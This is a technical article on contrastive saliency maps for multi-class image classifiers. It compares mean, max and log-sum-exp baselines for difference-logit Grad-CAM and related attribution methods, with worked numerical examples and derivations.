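# Difference-logit explanations of multi-class networks: how the false classes change a saliency map, and what the number of classes does to it

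## Logits, softmax and gradient-based saliency maps

A saliency map is a grid of numbers laid over a picture to show which parts a neural network's output depends on. Engineers use them to check whether an image classifier relies on the object it names or on something else in the scene. For example, in *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. After they balanced the training pictures, a second network relied on white coats and stethoscopes.

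Most saliency maps explain the raw score, or logit, that the network computes for one class. A difference-logit map explains that score minus some combination of the other classes' scores. Whether the subtraction changes the map depends on how the other scores are combined, and perhaps on how many classes there are.

### From features to probabilities

An image classifier of the usual kind works in two stages. A stack of layers first turns the image into a list of K numbers, its features, h_1 to h_K. A last linear layer then turns the features into one score per class. For class j the score is

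y_j = Σ_k w_jk h_k + b_j.

This score is the logit of class j. The K numbers w_jk form the class weight vector w_j, which the network learns in training along with the constant b_j. A network with C classes has C logits, and each can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_t = exp(y_t) / Σ_j exp(y_j),

where the sum runs over all C classes. Here t stands for the target class, the one whose prediction somebody wants explained. The other C − 1 classes are the false classes, or rivals.

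Suppose a network has three classes, tabby cat, lynx and teapot, with logits 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47, so the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels the sum and leaves exp(3 − 2), or about 2.72. The tabby probability is therefore about 2.72 times the lynx probability, whatever the teapot logit is.

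### What a gradient map measures

To draw a saliency map, one must first choose an output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the general task as finding how much each input feature contributes to a target output and arranging these contributions in the shape of the input. We call the chosen output S and the pixel values x_i.

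The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, the list of derivatives ∂S/∂x_i of the score S with respect to the inputs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. A single backward pass computes all of them. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels. A high value means that a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot.

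Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative with respect to that pixel, x_i · ∂S/∂x_i. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

Both methods use the slope at one point only, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is plainly what brought the output up to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ (for pictures, usually a black image) to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

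IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

### Grad-CAM and the class weight vector

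Selvaraju and colleagues objected that pixel-level gradient methods give nearly the same picture for different classes: the "cat" map and the "dog" map of one photograph are hard to tell apart. Grad-CAM works on a deeper layer instead, usually the last convolutional one. Such a layer produces a set of feature maps A_k, each a coarse grid of Z positions (14 × 14 in the VGG network they used) that records where a certain kind of feature occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the target logit over the grid,

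α_k = (1/Z) Σ_u ∂y_t/∂A_k(u),

where u runs over the positions. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and cuts off the negative part:

L(u) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k(u) ), with ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Selvaraju and colleagues made this cut because they wanted only the regions that support the class. They thought the negative regions probably belonged to other categories in the picture. Without the cut, the error in locating the main object on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. So evidence about other classes already affects the map here, but only by being removed.

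Many networks go straight from the last convolutional layer to the classifier by average pooling, which means that each feature h_k is the mean of its feature map, h_k = (1/Z) Σ_u A_k(u). For these networks one can work out the Grad-CAM weights by hand. The logit is y_t = Σ_k w_tk h_k + b_t, so a unit increase of A_k at a single position raises h_k by 1/Z and the logit by w_tk/Z. This derivative is the same at every position, and so is its average:

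α_k = w_tk / Z.

The channel weights equal the class weight vector up to the constant factor 1/Z. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this to show that Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which used the class weights directly.

The channel weights therefore do not depend on the image; only the feature maps do. Before the ReLU, the map splits the logit exactly across positions, since its values sum to Σ_k w_tk h_k, which is y_t without its constant. The map does not use the weight vector of any other class. In networks with further nonlinear layers after the convolutional ones, such as VGG, the channel weights vary from image to image and this equality no longer holds.

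Grad-CAM is old for the field but not obsolete. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) benchmarks attribution methods on four families of network. When methods are scored by whether the map's peak falls on the object, Grad-CAM ranks first on three of the families and last on the fourth, a transformer with linear attention.

### Why the target logit became the usual choice

Gradient explanations initially used class probabilities rather than logits. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, took derivatives of the class probability and noted that their explanation vector becomes zero wherever that probability is flat. Simonyan and colleagues used the unnormalised scores instead, for a reason that arose in a related technique, which synthesises an image to maximise the output for one class. A class's probability can rise merely because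 the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted the optimisation to concentrate on the class in question. They also tried maximising the probability and found the images less striking. The convention of using a single logit therefore began, at least in part, as a deliberate decision to leave out the false classes.

A second reason is numerical. Lerma and Lucas (2023) write out the derivatives of softmax in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* The derivative of p_t is p_t(1 − p_t) with respect to the target logit and −p_t p_j with respect to the logit of rival j. In the tabby example, these are 0.208 for the tabby logit, −0.183 for the lynx and −0.025 for the teapot. If the tabby logit rises from 3 to 12, the network becomes almost certain and the first derivative falls to about 0.00005, roughly four thousand times smaller. The others shrink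 with it, since no rival's probability can exceed 1 − p_t. This shrinking of the probability's gradient as the network nears certainty is called softmax saturation, and it does not affect the logit, which has no upper limit.

Saturation also affects methods that do not use plain gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues consider an output that maps the sum of two inputs to the range from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when both are zero. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first gets a contribution of 0.5, which is the output's whole increase. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, even though the first input has not changed. Measured on the logit, the first input's contribution is 100 in both cases. A year later, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) repeated the advice to explain the logit but noted the drawback that the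 linear layer before softmax does not normalise over all the classes, as softmax does.

The convention is now so settled that Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, label the gradient of y_t "original" when they compare it with alternatives. But it is not universal. Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients for an output between 0 and 1, and Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM code that starts from probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that integrate along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found roughly the reverse, with CAM-family methods doing better on probabilities and integration-based methods doing better on logits. The choice of output clearly changes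 the results, but the saturation argument does not seem to be enough to predict which output will work better. Below, "single-logit map" means a saliency map of y_t alone.

### What rescaling hides

Raw saliency values come on wildly different scales, so nearly everyone rescales a map before showing it or comparing it with another. Min–max normalisation is the common way to do this:

F′ = (F − min F) / (max F − min F).

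Min-max normalization maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) calls it the most common choice in its area, where networks trained only on image labels are used to find objects. *Does Explainability Transfer?* takes absolute values before applying the same formula, so that its scores reflect where the relevance lies and not how large the numbers are.

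This rescaling discards information, though its aim is sensible. Multiplying a map by any positive number, or adding any constant to it, leaves F′ unchanged. For example, the maps (2, 4, 10), (0.02, 0.04, 0.1) and (102, 104, 110) all become (0, 0.25, 1). The factor 1/Z in the Grad-CAM weights therefore doesn't affect F′, but two explanations can also look identical on screen when one is a hundred times weaker. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) warns that separately rescaled maps seem equally important even where their magnitudes differ drastically, and proposes one common normalising value for a whole set of images.

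Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum can stretch noise into an apparent signal when the map is otherwise empty. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which introduces a method for showing where a concept appears in a picture, compares this image-by-image scaling with scaling to bounds fixed in advance for each concept. On pictures without the concept, activation for one of the test classes was 0.44 with image-by-image scaling and 0.0001 with fixed bounds. Outliers cause the opposite problem, because a single very low value squeezes all the other values together near the top of the range.

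Min–max normalisation hides an added constant only if the map has not been clipped first. Grad-CAM applies a ReLU before this rescaling, so adding a constant to the values before the ReLU can change the final picture, while multiplying them by a positive factor does not. Suppose the values before the ReLU are −2, 1 and 4. The ReLU turns them into 0, 1 and 4, and rescaling gives 0, 0.25 and 1. If 2 is first added to each value, the result is 0, 0.5 and 1.

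### One logit, many differences

For simplicity, we can treat parts of the tabby picture as adding to the logits independently. A patch of fur adds 2 to both the tabby and lynx logits, and a collar adds 1 to the tabby logit alone. A map of the tabby logit therefore gives the fur twice the weight of the collar. Without the fur, the logits for tabby, lynx and teapot become 1, 0 and 0, and tabby still wins with a probability of 0.576. Without the collar, they become 2, 2 and 0, and tabby and lynx tie at 0.468 each. The fur raises the tabby logit relative to teapot, but only the collar raises it relative to lynx.

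Something close to this happens with real networks. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares two blue birds, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, which differ mainly in wing colour. Their class weight vectors are similar, so on a picture of a Blue Grosbeak the single-logit maps for the two classes are nearly identical, and both centre on the blue body that the species share.

With two classes the mismatch is plain from the algebra. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(y_2) and obtain

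p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(y_1 − y_2))),

in which neither logit appears except in the difference. With more classes there are more differences, but the principle is the same, since the same quantity added to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, go so far as to call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own", and observe that a large share of saliency research uses them all the same. The prediction depends on the differences between the logits, and the standard map is computed from only one of them.

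## The difference logit and its three baselines

### Two classes

With two classes, the probability of class 1 is σ(y_1 − y_2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, so there is only one logit difference to explain. We write g_j for the gradient of the logit y_j with respect to the pixels or feature-map values that a saliency method uses. The gradient of the difference is then g_1 − g_2, which is zero at a pixel that raises both logits equally.

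Some two-class networks compute a single number y and take σ(y) as the probability. Wang and Wang (2022) prove in *Why Not Other Classes?* that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent makes the weight vector of such a network equivalent to w_1 − w_2 in a network with two logits. The single-logit map of the one-output network is therefore already a difference map, unlike that of the two-output network, even though the two networks make the same predictions.

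Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, computed the two-class difference on chest X-rays, iris scans and faces. They preserved the relative sizes of the two maps by subtracting the false-class map from the true-class map before applying min–max normalisation. They did not go beyond two classes, partly because it is unclear what to subtract when there are several false classes.

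### Three ways to combine the rivals

The same researchers took up the multi-class case in *DiffGradCAM*. There Piland and colleagues replace the target logit in Grad-CAM with the difference logit

Δ_t = y_t − β,

where the baseline β is a function of the C − 1 false logits. They compare three baselines:

- mean: β = (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠t} y_j
- max: β = max_{j≠t} y_j
- log-sum-exp: β = log( (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠t} exp(y_j) )

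The log-sum-exp baseline is a smooth version of the maximum, because the exponentials make the largest logits dominate the sum. The factor 1/(C − 1) keeps the baseline between the mean and the maximum, and it doesn't change the gradient because it only subtracts the constant log(C − 1).

All three gradients have the same form:

∇Δ_t = g_t − Σ_{j≠t} q_j g_j.

The rival weights q_j are non-negative and add up to 1. For the log-sum-exp baseline, the chain rule gives q_j = exp(y_j) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(y_k). Dividing the numerator and denominator by the softmax sum gives p_j/(1 − p_t), the probability of rival j given that the answer is not the target. The table shows the weights for the earlier picture, with logits of 3 for tabby, 2 for lynx and 0 for teapot.

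| Baseline | Rival weight q_j | Value of β | Lynx weight | Teapot weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/(C − 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Max | 1 for the largest rival, 0 for the rest | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp | p_j/(1 − p_t) | 1.43 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If all the rivals have the same logit, the log-sum-exp weights are equal and the gradient is that of the mean baseline. If one rival's logit is far above the log-sum-exp of the others, the gradient approaches that of the max baseline. The max baseline has a kink where two rivals tie for the highest logit, so a tiny change to the image can switch which rival the map compares with the target. The log-sum-exp weights change smoothly. The weights q_j can also be spread over a few classes that resemble the target, as Finer-CAM does.

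Because the rival weights add up to 1, we can also write the gradient as

∇Δ_t = Σ_{j≠t} q_j (g_t − g_j).

Every such difference map is thus a weighted average of two-class comparisons (target against lynx, target against teapot and so on), and the baselines differ only in the weight they give each comparison.

The baselines also differ in what a positive Δ_t means. With the max baseline, Δ_t is positive exactly when the target has the highest logit. With the log-sum-exp baseline, it is positive when p_t exceeds 1/C, the probability of each class if all the logits were equal. With the mean baseline, it can be positive even when another class has a higher logit. For example, if the target is tabby and the logits are 3 for tabby, 4 for lynx and −10 for teapot, the mean of the other two logits is −3 and Δ_t is 6, although the network predicts lynx.

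None of the three versions takes extra computing time, because one backward pass from Δ_t is enough for any number of classes. Piland and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds per map for all three versions and 52 for ordinary Grad-CAM.

### A worked example: tabby, tiger and truck

Consider a network with three classes and three feature maps, which respond to fur, to facial markings and to wheels. Its last layer follows average pooling, and its class weight vectors, in the order fur, markings, wheels, are

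- tabby: (2, 1, −2)
- tiger: (2, −1, −2)
- truck: (−4, 0, 4)

The picture has three regions. The feature maps take the values (3, 0, 0) on the animal's body, (1, 2, 0) on its face and (0, 0, 1) in the background, which contains a wheel. Averaging over the regions gives the features 4/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The logits are therefore 2.67 for tabby, 1.33 for tiger and −4 for truck, and the tabby probability is 0.79.

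For such a network, Grad-CAM weights the feature maps by the class weight vector w_t, up to a constant factor. A difference map uses w_t − Σ q_j w_j instead. In the single-logit map, the body gets 3 × 2 = 6, the face gets 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the background gets −2.

| Map for "tabby" | Channel weights | Body, face, background before ReLU | After ReLU and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-logit | (2, 1, −2) | 6, 4, −2 | (1, 0.67, 0) |
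| Mean | (3, 1.5, −3) | 9, 6, −3 | (1, 0.67, 0) |
| Max | (0, 2, 0) | 0, 4, 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Log-sum-exp | (0.03, 2.00, −0.03) | 0.09, 4.02, −0.03 | (0.02, 1, 0) |

The mean baseline makes no visible difference to the map. In this network the weights in each channel add up to zero over the three classes, so the average rival vector is −½ times the tabby vector, and the mean map is 1.5 times the single-logit map. The max baseline removes the body from the map and leaves only the face, because the rival with the largest logit is the tiger, which has the same fur weight as the tabby. The log-sum-exp baseline gives the tiger a weight of 0.995 and the truck 0.005, so its map is almost the same as the max map.

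The mean map averages the two-class comparisons. Before the ReLU, the comparison with the tiger gives 0, 4 and 0, and the comparison with the truck gives 18, 8 and −6, so the body is the main evidence against the truck. Their average is 9, 6 and −3. The truck comparison dominates the average because its values are larger, even though the network gives the truck a probability of only 0.001.

With the max baseline, the maps for a picture's two leading classes are exact negatives of each other before the ReLU, because each class is the other's largest rival. Wang and Wang saw this on bird photographs and objected that the third class then has no effect on either map. In one picture, the bird's head counted towards both the network's first choice, the groove-billed ani, and its third, the shiny cowbird. The maps with log-sum-exp weights showed that the head counted more towards the cowbird, but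 the max maps did not.

### A common shift cancels

Wang and Wang use linear models to argue for subtracting the rival classes' logits. In these models, the usual attribution of feature i to the target class t is w_ti x_i. Adding the same number δ to the weight of feature i in every class raises every logit by δx_i, so the probabilities do not change. But the attribution also rises by δx_i, so a suitable δ can give the feature any score. The contrastive attribution (w_ti − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠t} w_ji) x_i stays the same, because the δ added to the target's weight cancels the δ added to the average of the other weights.

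The argument carries over to deep networks and to all three baselines. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, the added quantity need not be a constant and can be any function s(x) of the image. It adds the same gradient ∇s to every g_j and leaves the rival weights as they were. Since these weights add up to 1,

(g_t + ∇s) − Σ q_j (g_j + ∇s) = g_t − Σ q_j g_j.

Training does not constrain s(x), because the loss depends only on the probabilities. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), which reconstructs images from their logits, makes the same observation. Lerma and Lucas conclude that two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities near an image but single-logit maps that rank two features in opposite orders.

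Difference logits stay the same when every logit rises by the same amount, but raising a single logit can change them. Raising one rival's logit by 1 raises the mean baseline by 1/(C − 1), and it raises the max baseline by 1 if that rival already has the highest logit among the false classes. Piland and colleagues list as an advantage of difference logits that inflating a single logit leaves the gaps unchanged, which does not hold in these cases.

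The mean baseline is older than DiffGradCAM. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues proposed subtracting from each last-layer weight its average over all classes, so that a feature with the same weight for every class scores zero. The following year Shrikumar and colleagues made the same correction to the contributions themselves, and justified it by the fact that a common shift does not affect softmax. Their average includes the target class, but this changes only the scale:

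y_t − (1/C) Σ_j y_j = ((C − 1)/C) · (y_t − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠t} y_j).

Summing the false logits instead of averaging them removes the invariance when there are more than two classes. If every logit rises by c, then y_t − Σ_{j≠t} y_j changes by −(C − 2)c, which is zero for two classes but −998c for 1,000. In the tabby example, the summed version happens to give the usual map, (1, 0.67, 0), again because the weights in each channel add up to zero. Adding 3 to the fur weight of all three classes changes no probability and leaves the mean map at (1, 0.67, 0), but it changes the summed map to (0.6, 1, 0), moving the peak from the body to the face. The single-logit map also changes, to (1, 0.47, 0).

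It is easy to mistake the mean contrast for a plain sum. Eriksson and colleagues write it as a sum in one part of their reproduction, but elsewhere they say the mean map is close to the original because of a tiny scaling factor, which only the averaged version has.

### Explaining a probability gives the log-sum-exp map

The log-sum-exp baseline has a second justification, which the other two lack. The odds of the target are p_t/(1 − p_t). In this ratio the softmax sums cancel and leave exp(y_t) / Σ_{j≠t} exp(y_j). Taking logarithms gives

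log( p_t/(1 − p_t) ) = y_t − log Σ_{j≠t} exp(y_j).

The log-odds differ from the log-sum-exp difference logit only by the constant log(C − 1), so their gradient is exactly g_t − Σ q_j g_j, where the q_j are the log-sum-exp weights.

For log p_t, which is y_t minus the logarithm of the full softmax sum, the gradient is g_t − Σ_j p_j g_j, where the sum includes the target. Collecting the two target terms and using p_j = (1 − p_t) q_j for the rivals gives

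∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) g_t − Σ_{j≠t} p_j g_j = (1 − p_t) (g_t − Σ_{j≠t} q_j g_j).

Since ∇p_t = p_t ∇ log p_t, the probability itself has the gradient

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) (g_t − Σ_{j≠t} q_j g_j).

The three gradients point in the same direction and differ only by the positive factors 1, 1 − p_t and p_t(1 − p_t). For example, dividing the earlier softmax derivatives for tabby, lynx and teapot (0.208, −0.183 and −0.025) by 0.208 gives 1, −0.88 and −0.12, the log-sum-exp weights from the table above.

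On a single image each factor is one number, the same for every pixel, so rescaling removes it. Several proposals therefore give the same normalised map under different names. Wang and Wang's "weighted contrast" subtracts the rivals' maps with the weights exp(y_j) / Σ_{k≠t} exp(y_k), and they prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent to explaining the probability. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves as Theorem 3 that the Grad-CAM map of the probability, before the ReLU, is

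E_t^post = p_t Σ_{k≠t} p_k (E_t − E_k),

where E_k is the single-logit map of class k. This is the average of two-class comparisons once more, with log-sum-exp weights and the factor p_t(1 − p_t) in front. DiffGradCAM with the log-sum-exp baseline is the same map again. So is a map of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, with its sign reversed, since for a single correct class this loss is −log p_t.

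Piland and colleagues motivate their method differently. They write that the gradient of the true logit equals minus the sum of the gradients of the false logits, because softmax outputs add up to one. This makes the gradients of the probabilities sum to zero, but it doesn't constrain the gradients of the logits. The definition of the difference logit doesn't require the logit gradients to sum to zero.

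Rounding can break the equivalence. Networks usually run with about seven significant digits, so a probability extremely close to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. The target's coefficient p_t(1 − p_t) then becomes zero, and rescaling cannot restore it. In Cai's example, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, recognises an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the probability. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits avoids the problem, because the target's coefficient is then 1.

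Cai's own remedy is to explain y_t + log p_t, under the name ReST. This is a different map. Its gradient is

(2 − p_t) (g_t − r Σ_{j≠t} q_j g_j), with r = (1 − p_t)/(2 − p_t),

so the rivals have a total weight of r and not 1. That weight never exceeds one half. It is 0.23 for the tabby with probability 0.705 and falls to zero as the network becomes certain, when ReST turns into the single-logit map. A common shift therefore doesn't cancel in ReST.

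### Where the equivalence stops

If multiplying the gradient by a positive number multiplies a method's saliency map by the same number, then p_t, log p_t and the log-odds give the same normalised map. Plain gradients, input × gradient and Grad-CAM all have this property. Grad-CAM has it even with its final ReLU, because scaling by a positive number before or after a ReLU gives the same result. Subtracting the classes' separate maps gives the map of the difference logit only if the map is a linear function of the gradient, which is a stronger condition. Grad-CAM meets it only without the final ReLU. Wang and Wang leave the ReLU out, but they say this is because they treat the negative regions as contrastive features.

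Eriksson and colleagues extended the proof to XGradCAM, a variant that averages the gradient with weights taken from the feature maps. They too removed the ReLU. For FullGrad, which also counts the contributions of the network's constant terms, they had to remove an absolute value. The resulting maps were negative everywhere and became readable only after normalisation.

Subtracting after the ReLU gives a different answer. In the tabby example, the three single-logit maps after the ReLU are (6, 4, 0) for tabby, (6, 0, 0) for tiger and (0, 0, 4) for truck. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives (3, 4, −2). A second ReLU and normalisation turn this into (0.75, 1, 0), whereas the true mean map is (1, 0.67, 0). The two maps differ because the first ReLU erased the truck's strongly negative value on the body, which was the best evidence that the animal was not a truck.

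The equivalence also fails for integrated gradients, because both the factor p_t(1 − p_t) and the rival weights change along the path from the black image to the actual one, so no single factor can be taken out of the integral. Wang and Wang include integrated gradients in their list, relying on a result for ReLU networks without bias terms. In these networks, scaling the input scales every logit by the same factor, so the logit gradients stay the same along the path and integrated gradients reduce to input × gradient. This holds only for the logits, because softmax probabilities do not scale this way.

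Suppose the network behind the tabby, lynx and teapot logits had no bias terms. At the black image all the logits would be zero, and lynx and teapot would each have a rival weight of 0.5. Along the path from the black image to the input, the lynx weight would rise to 0.88 and average 0.72. Integrated gradients of the log-odds would therefore subtract 0.72 of the lynx attribution, whereas input × gradient subtracts 0.88. Integrated gradients of the probability would also weight each point by p_t(1 − p_t), so for a very confident prediction most of the attribution would come from the part of the path before the probability levels off.

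A comparison by Lerma and Lucas fits this analysis. In a picture they show for the image classifier VGG19, the Grad-CAM maps of p_t and log p_t are nearly indistinguishable. The two maps differ visibly when they are made with RSI Grad-CAM, which accumulates gradients along a path.

Grad-CAM++ is a less clear-cut case. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, replaced Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradient with a weighted sum of its positive values:

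α_k = Σ_u a_k(u) · ReLU( ∂S/∂A_k(u) ).

The coefficients a_k(u) depend on higher derivatives of the output S. Their formula appears in *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) as

a_k(u) = S″ / ( 2S″ + Σ_v A_k(v) S‴ ),

where S″ and S‴ are the second and third derivatives of S with respect to A_k(u). The probability, its logarithm and the log-odds have parallel gradients, but their higher derivatives do not share one common factor, so the coefficients differ. The usual shortcut replaces S″ and S‴ with the square and the cube of the gradient. Then even doubling the gradient changes the coefficients, because the square grows fourfold and the cube eightfold.

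The discrepancy may be small in practice. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, conclude that the Grad-CAM++ coefficients make very little difference and that the method is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero. If so, the three outputs should give nearly identical Grad-CAM++ maps, because a positive factor also passes through the ReLU that removes the negative gradients.

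Subtracting separate Grad-CAM++ maps still fails. The markings channel has a weight of 1 for tabby and −1 for tiger, a difference of 2. If each weight first passes through a ReLU, the −1 becomes 0 and the difference is only 1. Removing this inner ReLU is a poor fix, because Chattopadhay and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ without it did worse than plain Grad-CAM on 2,510 test images. Piland and colleagues' DiffGradCAM++ avoids the problem by forming the difference logit first and then applying Grad-CAM++ to it.

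### Earlier contrastive methods

Researchers contrasted classes before anyone wrote down a difference logit for Grad-CAM, mostly with methods that use a rule other than the gradient to pass a score back through the layers. In excitation backprop (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*), each neuron divides its share among the neurons below it in proportion to their activation times their connecting weight, and those with negative weights get nothing. The contrastive version adds an imaginary "non-elephant" output whose weights are those of "elephant" with the signs reversed. It subtracts the "non-elephant" map from the "elephant" map and sets negative values to zero. Both maps come from the weight vector of one class, so the contrast doesn't involve any other actual class.

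Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, started from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of similar rules that conserve the total score from layer to layer. They found that LRP maps for different classes on the same image were almost identical. They attributed this to the pattern of active neurons, which determines where relevance can flow and is the same for every class. Their contrastive LRP (CLRP) subtracts a map for an opposite concept and again sets negative values to zero. One version reverses the signs of the target's weights. The other spreads the target's score evenly over the remaining classes, so each starts with −y_t/(C − 1). This second version is the counterpart of the mean baseline.

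Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that an even penalty can erase relevance that belongs to the target. They noticed that CLRP worked less well on a water ouzel, one of about 60 kinds of bird in ImageNet. Their method, SGLRP, starts from the softmax derivatives, which are p_t(1 − p_t) for the target and −p_t p_j for each rival class j. These are the log-sum-exp weights, and they make a competing object in the picture lose more relevance than an absent class.

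Suppose each region in the tabby example receives relevance in proportion to its activation. Contrastive excitation backprop then gives (1, 0.67, 0), the same as the single-logit map. CLRP with the evenly spread score gives (0.82, 1, 0), and SGLRP gives (0, 1, 0). But even SGLRP is not invariant to a common shift. Its propagation rule divides by each class's total positive contribution, and adding the same number to every class's fur weight changes those totals by different proportions.

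## Why subtracting the average false class changes so little

In the network with the tabby, the tiger and the truck, the mean baseline left the map unchanged because each channel's weights sum to zero across the classes. Something similar happens in trained networks. On photographs of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that the mean map was almost the same as the ordinary Grad-CAM map, and Piland and colleagues report that the mean version of DiffGradCAM can reproduce Grad-CAM on ImageNet classifiers. The published explanations of this match are only partly right. The match depends on whether the class weight vectors cancel when added together, which depends mostly on how the network learned them.

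### What the subtraction removes

As noted above, the mean difference logit is C/(C − 1) times y_t − ȳ, where ȳ is the average of all C logits. Min–max normalisation removes the factor, so the mean baseline can change the rescaled map only through the gradient of ȳ. Because the last layer is linear,

ȳ = Σ_k w̄_k h_k + b̄,

where w̄ is the average class weight vector and b̄ the average constant. If w̄ is zero, ȳ is the same number for every image. Its gradient is then zero too, and the mean map equals the single-logit map after rescaling, however complicated the layers below the last one are.

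Neither the ReLU in Grad-CAM nor the path in integrated gradients changes this result. Since w̄ does not depend on the image, the gradient of ȳ is zero at every point along the path. Grad-CAM++ with its usual shortcut gives a slightly different map because its coefficients change when the gradient grows by the factor C/(C − 1), but with 1,000 classes that factor is only 1.001.

### Does the division explain it?

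Wang and Wang give two reasons why subtracting the average barely changes the saliency maps for their bird pictures: positive and negative values from different classes cancel each other in the sum, and dividing by 199 makes the contrast term much smaller. Eriksson and colleagues, who reproduced the result, mention only the second reason, the "tiny scaling factor".

The average of the 199 false-class weight vectors is short only if the vectors at least partly cancel. Dividing by 199 is not enough to make it short, because the sum also has 199 terms. If all the vectors were identical, their average would be that same vector at full length, regardless of the number of classes.

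To see how much, suppose that every class weight vector has length 1 and that any two of them have the same cosine ρ (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite). The average of the C − 1 rival vectors then has the squared length

1/(C − 1) + ((C − 2)/(C − 1)) · ρ.

When the false classes are unrelated (ρ = 0), their average vector has length 1/√(C − 1). This falls towards zero as the number of classes C grows, though much more slowly than 1/(C − 1). For any positive ρ, the length approaches √ρ instead of zero. If all the class vectors sum to zero, the average false-class vector is −w_t/(C − 1), which points in the opposite direction to the target's vector w_t. Subtracting it therefore multiplies w_t by C/(C − 1) without changing its direction.

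The table gives the length of the average rival vector and, in brackets, the angle by which subtracting it turns the target's vector.

| Class vectors | 7 classes | 200 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 0.41 (22°) | 0.07 (4°) | 0.03 (2°) |
| Pairwise cosine ρ = 0.25 | 0.61 (37°) | 0.50 (30°) | 0.50 (30°) |
| Sum to zero | 0.17 (0°) | 0.005 (0°) | 0.001 (0°) |

Subtracting the rivals' plain sum instead of their average would show which case a network is in. In a zero-sum network the rivals add up to −w_t, so subtracting their sum gives 2w_t, and the rescaled map is unchanged. With 199 unrelated rivals of unit length, the sum has length √199, about 14, and would outweigh the target. Dividing by 199 therefore matters in this case, although cancellation has already reduced the length from 199 to 14. Eriksson and colleagues write the contrast as a plain sum for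 one experiment, in which following the mean gradient raised the target logit much as following the ordinary gradient did. If their program used that formula, the result favours the zero-sum account.

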